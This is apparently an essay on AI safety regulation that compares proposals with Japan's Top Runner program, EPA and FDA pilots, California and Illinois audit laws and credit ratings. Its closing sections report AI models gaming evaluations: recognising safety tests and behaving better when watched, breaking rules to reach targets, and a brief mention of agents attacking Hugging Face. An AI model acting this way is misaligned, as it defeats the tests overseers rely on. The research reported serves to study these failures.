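A regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and review them on a fixed cycle. It would draw on the industry's best practices, independent research, the findings of government examiners, and technical analysis by CAISI, the federal testing center now called CAISSI. If a developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require more of every developer in the next cycle. The regulator could replace a technical rule that had become unnecessary, but it could never reduce the public's margin of safety.

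ARI wants the regulator to use its own judgment, whereas Japan's officials have to start from the best performer. The regulator could therefore demand more than any developer had yet done. ARI points out that developers can currently revise their own safety commitments at will, so a standard copied from the best of them might still be too low.

ARI is also right not to use averaging. If one household buys an inefficient refrigerator, another household's efficient one makes up for the wasted electricity. But if a developer releases one very safe model and one dangerous one, a criminal will use the dangerous one.

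Japan's deadlines would be far too long for AI, since a developer may replace its models several times in three years. ARI doesn't fix the length of its review cycle, but it would give senior officials an emergency power to halt the development or release of a model at once if a danger arose between reviews. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

The hardest part of Top Runner to copy may be its common unit of measurement. Officials can tell whether a new refrigerator standard is stricter than the old one because both are in kilowatt-hours, but safety margins have no such unit. Suppose a developer replaces a filter that blocks 98 percent of dangerous requests with one that blocks 97 percent but is much harder to disable. ARI's regulator would have to decide whether the new filter protected the public better or worse.

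AI developers may also have more reason to delay safety improvements than television makers had to delay efficiency improvements, because television buyers valued efficiency. Amano and Ohashi estimate that households would pay $157 to $260 for an improvement that saved about $74 in electricity over ten years, perhaps because efficient sets also had other attractive features. A company that delayed an efficient television therefore lost sales. Few customers would pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, so a developer that delayed a better safeguard would lose much less.

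If the immediate gain in the invented example is $2 million instead of $10 million, the manufacturer will release its improvement only when there is at least an 87 percent chance that a rival will do so first. Because there are few frontier developers, they may be able to guess whether a rival is about to raise the standard.

But ARI's regulator could examine more than Japan's Top Runner program, which measures products on the market. Under the blueprint, government teams would test models before and after release and inspect developers' safety practices from the inside, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. Examiners or legally protected whistleblowers might reveal that a developer has never switched on a filter that works well in the laboratory, but examiners couldn't find a safeguard that the developer had decided not to invent.

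### Do the leaders' rules shut out their rivals?

Leading companies can easily meet rules based on what they already do, so critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies steer regulation to their own advantage. The suspicion has grown since the leading developers began asking for binding rules. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open models erode their commercial edge. AI Central's newsletter article *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that audits and embedded evaluators require lawyers and compliance staff whom the largest companies can easily afford.

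Suppose complying with a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 20 percent of a $100 million annual AI budget, but 0.6 percent of a $3.3 billion one.

The usual reply is that the law can exempt small companies. ARI would cover only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach.

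The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would use several tiers. The heaviest duties would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter article by the commentator amuse on X. The spending threshold averages roughly $3.3 billion a year, more than 30 times ARI's, although the two don't count exactly the same costs.

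Thresholds like these resolve the objection for start-ups. They help less once a company has just crossed the threshold and must match safeguards designed by far richer rivals. The television study offers such a company only limited reassurance, since the leading television makers gained no advantage from strict standards because their rivals could meet them at a similar cost. Costs probably differ more between the largest AI developers and the rest, so a leader could profit from a strict rule even if the rule also made the public safer.

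A higher threshold protects more companies from this burden but leaves more models uncovered, and a developer's small size doesn't make its model less dangerous. ARI acknowledges that better methods may let developers match today's frontier models with less computing power. It wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually to define frontier models by what they can do. Even then, a company spending less than $100 million a year on training would be exempt, however dangerous its model was. Legislators can't fully satisfy both concerns, but they could pay for small developers' tests instead of exempting them.

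The objection is stronger against rules that specify how a company must reduce a danger. If the regulator requires the leaders' own procedures, a rival gains nothing from having a cheaper and equally safe method. The rival can use that method if the regulator instead requires a result, such as resistance to a certain level of attack. Top Runner sets efficiency targets that manufacturers may reach however they like.

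### Performance Track

The EPA's Performance Track was voluntary and wasn't designed to raise the legal minimum. A factory or other facility could apply if it had a good record of obeying environmental law and a working environmental management system, which is a set of internal procedures for monitoring and reducing environmental harm. The facility also had to show past improvements, promise specific new ones, report on them every year, and keep the local community informed.

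In return, the EPA publicized the facility's membership, made it a low priority for routine inspections, and relaxed some administrative rules. Inspectors could then spend more time on facilities that seemed more likely to break the law.

Membership in Performance Track was a weaker sign of good performance than the EPA had hoped. In 2007 the agency's inspector general found that most of the members it sampled hadn't kept all their promises. Some had worse records on compliance or toxic releases than was typical for their industry. The EPA closed the program in 2009, soon after a change of administration.

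Several of Performance Track's entry requirements concerned procedures and promises, which a facility could have without being especially clean. The same is true of many indicators in the AI Safety Index. But a bad grade in the Index only embarrasses a developer, while a mistaken admission to Performance Track meant fewer inspections at a facility that needed them.

Even if members had all been cleaner than other facilities, they might have been just as clean before they joined. A fair test would compare them with facilities that had equally good records but didn't join.

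### The software pilot

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to test a similar idea with medical software. Companies update software so often that it can be out of date before a full review of each product or major change is finished, so the FDA considered certifying the developer instead. It would examine how a developer controlled quality, protected patients and dealt with faults, then give a trusted developer's products a shorter review, or no review before release for some low-risk products. The FDA would also monitor how the software performed in use. Nine companies joined the pilot, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung.

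The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to run such a program. American law requires the agency to judge whether a medical device is safe and effective, and it can't substitute a judgment that the manufacturer is well run.

The pilot's end therefore shows that a regulator can spend five years developing a reward it has no legal power to give, but not that certifying companies is unsafe. An AI law that promised faster approval would have to specify which checks the regulator could shorten, and for whom.

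### Faster approval for trusted AI developers

Faster approval could be valuable to AI developers. In August, ARI wrote that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. A developer facing an unpredictable delay might do a lot to get a short, predictable one. The auction's designers suggest faster approval as a possible premium, and a regulator could also offer it to any developer with a good safety record.

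But lighter oversight would save an AI regulator much less than it could save the EPA, which oversees a very large number of facilities. Suppose an AI regulator has 100 weeks of examiners' time a year and divides it equally among five developers. If it halves the time for two trusted developers, each of the other three gets less than seven extra weeks. The regulator would also know much less about two companies whose models may be among the most capable in the world.

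A good record is also weaker evidence for an AI developer than for a factory. A factory that has run the same equipment cleanly for ten years will probably run it cleanly next year. A new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and its developer's record is weak evidence of how the model will use them. The record is even weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a careless developer is also likely to have gone several years without one.

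Trusted status could also make the problem of incumbents worse. A new developer has no record, so it would wait longer than its established rivals, no matter how careful it was. The regulator could let a newcomer qualify by passing a full examination of its first model, but established developers would still have a head start.

ARI's blueprint gives developers no legal reward for passing an examination. Good results wouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits or create a presumption that it had been careful, so it would still have a reason to look for dangers the examiners missed.

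A regulator that wants to reward good developers could test their models first without shortening the tests. Earlier release might be worth a lot to them, and the public would lose no protection. The regulator could also spend less effort on routine paperwork, but it should keep unannounced inspections and examine any much more capable model from scratch. If a regulator had relaxed its checks on OpenAI because the company had the top risk assessment grade in the AI Safety Index, it would have done so in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

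## California's outside verifiers and competition among graders

A regulator that doesn't have enough examiners can let private organizations assess AI developers instead. California chose this approach on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under these laws, the state registers or approves third-party verifiers, which assess a developer's safety against a standard.

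### What the laws require

AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law on AI. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer, sell or carry out these audits, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To join the register, an auditor has to pay a fee, describe its services and methods, list any certifications and name the laws it audits against, but it doesn't have to pass a test. The register must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditors listed.

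SB 813 creates a more selective category, independent verification organizations, for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will have input on who qualifies to assess it.

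In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which makes audits compulsory. From 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), no other state requires such audits. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

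| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may assess | Auditors with proven expertise in AI risk | Any registered auditor | A competent auditor with experience of using frontier safety experts |
| Who approves them | Government Operations Agency | The same agency registers them but doesn't vouch for them | The developer makes its own choice |
| Who pays | The assessed company, at market rates | Usually the audited company | The developer |
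| Must developers take part? | No | No, but a company that wants a compliance audit must use a registered auditor | Yes, every year |
| What the developer gains | Some help in a lawsuit | Nothing specific | It meets its legal duty |
| How a verifier loses approval | Misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity and similar failures | Any violation, after notice and a chance to correct or contest it | It has no state approval to lose |

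An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it, but the developer chooses the framework's danger thresholds. An audit could therefore catch a developer breaking its promises, but one with weak promises could still pass.

Illinois requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of its audit report within 30 days, while California's AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers.

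California offers developers a modest incentive instead. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an auditor's examination of the model under a state-recognized standard is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it.

An earlier draft of the bill offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the attorney general would have authorized private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify models. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

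According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a later draft would have had a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceeded it. A careful developer could then have earned a mark that its rivals lacked. The enacted law has neither the presumption nor the advanced standard, so it gives developers little reason to compete on safety.

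### Why let private regulators compete

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a "regulatory market" for AI. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) describe how it would work in *Both Eyes Open*. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum rate at which a model helps with dangerous requests, and require every developer to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators might be able to fine developers, demand audits and revoke licences.

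Private regulators would compete for developers' business by finding better ways to reach the government's target. Suppose one regulator needs six weeks of expert testing to find a model's weaknesses, and another builds an automated tester that finds the same weaknesses in one week. Developers would switch to the second unless the first improved. A government agency with no competitors would have less reason to look for a faster method. The government would only have to check whether developers were reaching the target, and it could revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients kept missing it.

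California's version is much weaker, because its verifiers can't fine or stop anyone and no developer has to hire one.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system with a bigger reward. The government would authorize several private bodies, which could differ in their standards, methods and prices. A developer that met one body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The developer would still be liable for its own failures, such as letting a model escape from a test and defraud people.

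Ball's case rests partly on the weaknesses of lawsuits. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, one case at a time, and they sometimes award very different sums for similar harms. Only about half of the money reaches victims. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever is richest. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whoever was to blame.

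He also compares AI to telephones and electricity. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company over a criminal's call, and Ball thinks AI developers likewise shouldn't be responsible for everything people do with AI. But a phone company doesn't help the criminal write a script, as an AI model can. AI developers also already screen requests and refuse some, so they can prevent misuse in a way that a phone company can't.

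Protection from these lawsuits would also remove one of the few financial reasons developers have to prevent harm to outsiders, and the private bodies' standards would have to replace that incentive. The more the protection was worth, the more a developer would gain from finding a body with low standards. Ball recognizes that private bodies could start a race to the bottom by asking less of developers to attract them, and his proposal includes safeguards against it.

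SB 813 is linked to Ball's work through an organization called Fathom. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill, and Ball was a Fathom fellow when he wrote his proposal.

### What happened with credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that graded them. A bank pooled thousands of home loans and divided the income into slices. Investors in the top slice got their money first, so that slice could earn a triple-A grade, the highest, even if some borrowers were likely to default. The agency decided how big the triple-A slice could be. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most generous one.

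This kind of shopping inflates grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose 75 percent of a pool deserves a triple-A grade, and each agency's honest estimate is equally likely to be 70 or 80 percent. A bank that has to use a particular agency gets 75 percent on average. A bank that can pick the higher of two estimates gets 80 percent three times out of four, for an average of 77.5. With three agencies, the average is almost 79. The grades investors see are therefore too high, and adding competitors raises them further. Agencies that keep losing business then have a reason to raise their estimates.

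John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang looked for inflated grades in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from bundles of other debts, including mortgage securities. A leading agency had often allowed a larger triple-A slice than its main model supported, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Of the triple-A CDOs from before April 2007, 91.2 percent met only the agency's default standard for the next grade down.

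The comparison with the agency's own standards matters because the fall in house prices would have led to downgrades even if the original grades had been honest. But the comparison doesn't prove that the agency graded generously to win business.

Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn tested the effect of competition more directly in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated corporate bond grading until a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher grades, and those grades predicted defaults less accurately. Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues later disputed that Fitch was the cause and attributed the pattern to differences between industries.

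AI verifiers could be under more pressure than the rating agencies were, because there are few frontier developers. A verifier that audits five of them for equal fees loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. California and Illinois prohibit fees that depend on an assessment's result. This stops a developer from paying extra for a good report, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can still hire another verifier next year.

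A verifier's reputation offers some protection against lenient grading, since a certificate is worth less once people know anyone can get one. But the inflated credit ratings came to light only when the housing market collapsed. An AI verifier could likewise be lenient for years before an accident revealed it.

### How to pay a verifier

Bova and colleagues find that paying verifiers for every unsafe developer they catch does not make verifiers stricter. Their model builds on Han and colleagues' model of a technology race, in which hasty developers move faster but risk disaster.

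In the new model, a verifier can be diligent or lax. A diligent verifier spends 1 more than a lax one on experts and tests and has a 60 percent chance of catching a hasty developer, while a lax verifier never catches one. Developers know which kind of verifier they have before they decide how careful to be, and some are careful only when the verifier is diligent.

The government can offer verifiers a bounty of 1.2 for catching hasty developers, or pay every verifier 1.2 by default and take the money back from one that misses a hasty developer. The table shows the verifier's profit.

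| How developers behave | Bounty: diligent verifier | Bounty: lax verifier | Default payment: diligent verifier | Default payment: lax verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always hasty | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only if the verifier is diligent | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Developers eventually learn to behave as in the last row. A diligent verifier then deters all its clients from haste, so it never earns a bounty and loses the 1 it spent. It does better by becoming lax, and its clients become hasty again. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because the verifier would still have nobody to catch. The default payment instead rewards the verifier for deterring haste, so diligence earns 0.2 and laxity earns nothing.

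The default payment also has weaknesses. If developers are careful whatever the verifier does, a lax verifier earns 1.2 and a diligent one only 0.2, so verifiers may become complacent and developers may then take advantage. If developers are always hasty, a diligent verifier loses money because it keeps its payment only 36 percent of the time. The payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to make diligence worthwhile in that case. Bova and colleagues warn that payments this large would also slow developers when risk is low, but they accept that larger payments may be justified if an accident would greatly harm outsiders.

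The scheme also depends on the government discovering when a verifier has missed something, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only half of the misses, a lax verifier with hasty clients would keep 0.6 on average, more than the 0.2 a diligent one earns. The payment would then have to exceed 2 for diligence to be more profitable, or 10 if the government discovered only one miss in ten.

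The government has to detect unsafe development without relying on the verifier. It also has to judge whether a competent verifier would have noticed the problem, or it will punish verifiers for missing dangers that nobody knew about. It could learn about some of the problems verifiers miss from whistleblowers and incident reports. But a developer might hide a failure that nobody outside the company sees, so the government would also need to run some tests itself. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a regulatory market can't replace public monitoring. The government would need fewer examiners than if it assessed every developer itself, but they would have to be just as skilled.

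The model also assigns each developer a verifier, which leaves out the problem that undermined credit ratings: the companies being rated chose their raters. Suppose a developer could choose its verifier and would pay a lax one an extra 3. The default payment would then have to exceed 4, even if the government discovered every miss. Releasing a frontier model sooner can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the government might not be able to outbid a developer that wants a lax verifier.

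### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators employee-like access in September 2026, without a law requiring it. Because the arrangement is voluntary, each company decides what its evaluators see, and an evaluator can do little if a company withholds full access. According to thezvi, both companies have withheld it.

The companies legitimately worry that an evaluator who works with two rivals could carry secrets from one to the other. Illinois gives auditors a right to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but lets the developer ban copying and note-taking and require auditors to read the material on its premises. An auditor who can't take notes, however, will find it harder to get a second opinion or to defend a critical report later.

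AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor couldn't assess, and any important gaps in the evidence it received. If embedded evaluators published the same information, readers could tell whether the evaluators had looked and found no problems or hadn't been allowed to look.

Financial ties also raise doubts about evaluators' independence. Gray Swan, for example, does business with the developers it tests. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't judge a safeguard it played a major part in designing for the company, or take on an audit if its business ties would reasonably be expected to affect its objectivity. Gray Swan therefore couldn't audit a filter it had built for a developer. But the rules apply only to audits of compliance with state law, so they wouldn't affect Gray Swan's public tracker.

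The final version of AB 1405 also has weaker limits on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and apply for a job there days later.

A longer ban would make auditors harder to find, because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those people move between research, government and the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, lists two contributors who have since joined developers. Ball, who was an adviser, went to OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic. Such moves matter even if nobody has done anything wrong, because an auditor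 who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to criticize it. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI.

### Taking the choice away from developers

The most direct way to stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier is for the regulator to assign verifiers to them. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the regulator would pay the verifiers from it.

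Gujarat's system for environmental audits assigns auditors to factories, pays them centrally and rechecks their work. Before the state adopted it in 2015, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested it in a two-year experiment with several hundred factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Auditors at a randomly chosen group of factories worked under the new system, and they were 80 percent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory was within a pollution limit. The factories in this group also cut their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each would achieve alone.

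In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a public board would have assigned agencies to grade complex securities. The final law required only a study of this system, which regulators never introduced.

Random assignment would remove much of the benefit that Hadfield and Clark hoped for from competition. A verifier that gets the same amount of work however well it performs has no reason to invent better tests. The regulator could solve this by giving more assignments to verifiers that find more of the faults the regulator already knows about. Verifiers would then compete for the regulator's approval instead of the developers'.

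To find out which verifiers deserve more work, the regulator would have to repeat some of their audits. Suppose a verifier keeps a client worth $1 million a year by being lenient, and the regulator rechecks one audit in ten. Leniency is then unprofitable only if getting caught costs the verifier more than $10 million. A fine that large might bankrupt a small firm, but losing the right to audit anyone could cost it nearly as much. AB 1405 lets California remove an auditor from the register but provides for investigations only after someone reports a violation. Outsiders may never see the audit report, so most complaints would probably have to come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation.

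Liability is the remaining option. If people hurt by a model could sue a verifier that had carelessly approved it, the verifier would have a reason to be thorough even when the regulator wasn't checking its work. This would work best for ordinary harms, such as fraud or stolen data. A verifier with $20 million in assets couldn't pay more than that in damages, so liability would give it no more reason to prevent a $1 billion disaster than a $20 million one. Fear of lawsuits might also lead verifiers to avoid the developers that most need an audit, or to fill their reports with disclaimers.

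California could adopt some of these remedies without new legislation. AB 1405 lets the agency set further standards for auditors' independence, which might include restoring the 12-month wait before an auditor can join a company it has audited. Assigning auditors would probably need another law, because SB 813 lets each developer decide whether to hire a verifier.

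## Gaming the tests: diesel cars, AI leaderboards and models that recognise evaluations

An honest and independent verifier can still publish a misleading score, because developers prepare for tests they expect to take. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He was writing about monetary policy, where measures of the money supply became poor guides to the economy once officials relied on them.

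A safety score can still be informative when companies work to raise it. Carmakers have designed cars for crash tests for decades, and cars with better ratings still protect people better. How misleading an AI developer's score becomes depends on how the developer raises it. The developer can shift its effort to the dangers the regulator measures, or choose or tune a model to suit the test. Its model can also behave differently when someone is testing it.

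### Moving effort to what the test measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. For example, if a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, teachers may spend less time teaching creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

A hypothetical AI developer has six safety engineers. Some train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and the others stop the model from misbehaving inside the company. The regulator can test only the first task. On either task, the first engineer assigned adds 10 points of safety, the second 8, the third 6, the fourth 4, the fifth 2 and the sixth none. Each point saves the developer $1 million in lawsuits and lost business, and the regulator pays an extra reward for each point it can measure.

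| Reward per measured point | Engineers on tested work | Engineers on untested work | Measured safety | Unmeasured safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| $1 million | 4 | 2 | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| $4 million | 5 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

A reward of $4 million per point raises the published score by a quarter but lowers total safety by a sixth, and the regulator sees only the rise in the score.

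Total safety falls because the developer has a fixed number of engineers. If it could hire more for $5 million each, the same reward would lead it to add two engineers to the tested work and keep three on the untested work, raising total safety to 54. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, too, a reward for one task harms another only if the two compete for the worker's attention. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a frontier developer would probably have to take some of them off other work.

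Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a weak reward, or none, can be better than a strong one when an important task can't be measured. They also suggested giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An AI regulator could similarly require a minimum number of staff for internal monitoring, so that developers couldn't reassign them to work that raises the score. Without such a rule, developers might improve only what raises their score, just as several carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS crashed.

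### Choosing the version that scores best

The best-documented case of developers selecting models for a test comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard scores models from these votes, much as chess ratings score players from wins and losses. The scores measure what users like rather than safety, but developers could also select models to do well on a safety ranking.

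*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few developers had tested several private versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in early 2025.

This raises a developer's score even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

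The same luck would inflate a safety score. Suppose a model fails 10 percent of the time and a regulator tests it on 200 requests. If the developer submits 27 equally safe versions and publishes only the best result, the published failure rate will average about 6 percent.

LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. It also said that the simulation Singh and colleagues had used to estimate the benefit of private testing depended on an arbitrary assumption. Singh and colleagues describe the simulation's result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as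 new votes came in.

New votes remove the luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version that best suits the voters. LMArena considers that advantage legitimate because users get a model they prefer. This defense wouldn't work for a safety test if the chosen version did well on the test's questions but was no safer otherwise.

Developers can also train a model for the test. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that increasing the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70 percent raised the win rate on a similar set of questions from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The models improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that this test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to its leaderboard. But many safety benchmarks also use fixed questions and AI judges, so the result may apply to them more directly. (Several of the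 researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.)

The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several versions privately. But if a developer releases a model it tested this way, the score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer that wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This addresses a complaint about Llama 4. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that one Llama 4 model reached second place, possibly because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that the public couldn't use. Arena hasn't adopted Singh and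 colleagues' main proposal, to publish every score permanently.

### Safety tests that reward capability

A developer may also be able to raise its safety score just by building a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored the capabilities of 26 chat models using tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then checked whether the more capable models also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

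| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

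About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability or the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. A test that tracks capability can still measure something useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect. But a regulator that rewarded high TruthfulQA scores would mostly be rewarding developers for what they already wanted to do. It would also favour more capable models, which tend to know more about biological weapons.

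The models in that study are now old, but newer research has found related problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model came first on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but second to last at resisting prompt injection. It may have come first partly because it is less capable. The test scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a weak agent may rank as safer because it fails at tasks it did not refuse.

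In another of the benchmarks, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. The score combines the share of unsafe records caught, which is 100 percent for this program, with the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct, which is 53 percent because 53 percent of the records are unsafe. A measure that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records would give the program 0.5, no better than guessing.

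More capable models don't do better on every safety test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families in 40 scenarios that tempt an agent to break a rule to reach its target. The newer model broke the rules less often in five families and more often in four. The violation rate rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

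### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that could detect an emissions test. In the American laboratory test, a car stays in place on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognized the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road.

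In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported the emissions of three diesel cars, which they had fitted with portable instruments and driven on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the same kinds of roads, so the standard was achievable.

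For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. In September 2015 it admitted using the software, after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

An AI model may recognize a test even if nobody programmed it to. It can notice made-up data, inconsistent replies from a simulated tool, or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. Researchers usually measure this evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers and counting how often it mentions being tested. This method misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down.

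Evaluation awareness can develop as a side effect of ordinary training. OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied an early stage in the training of the company's o3 model, before any safety training. In tests of whether the model would misbehave, the share of cases in which it mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on tests of this kind.

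The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which has made testing before release harder. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found the same ability in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

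A safety ranking can therefore put two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A misbehaves in 8 percent of real situations, but recognises three-quarters of tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate is 2 percent. Model B misbehaves in 4 percent of real situations and never recognises a test, so its measured rate is 4 percent. Model A ranks first even though it is twice as likely to misbehave in real situations.

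Anthropic has found some evidence that awareness of being tested makes its models look better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on research group FAR.AI's website, describes an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed patterns inside the model associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often but misbehaved more. A discussion under *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card (a developer's published account of a model and its tests) that reports a moderate increase in misbehavior from a similar experiment. With its awareness suppressed, the model behaved worse than Claude Opus 4.5, but the comparison isn't fair because Anthropic hadn't suppressed awareness in Opus.

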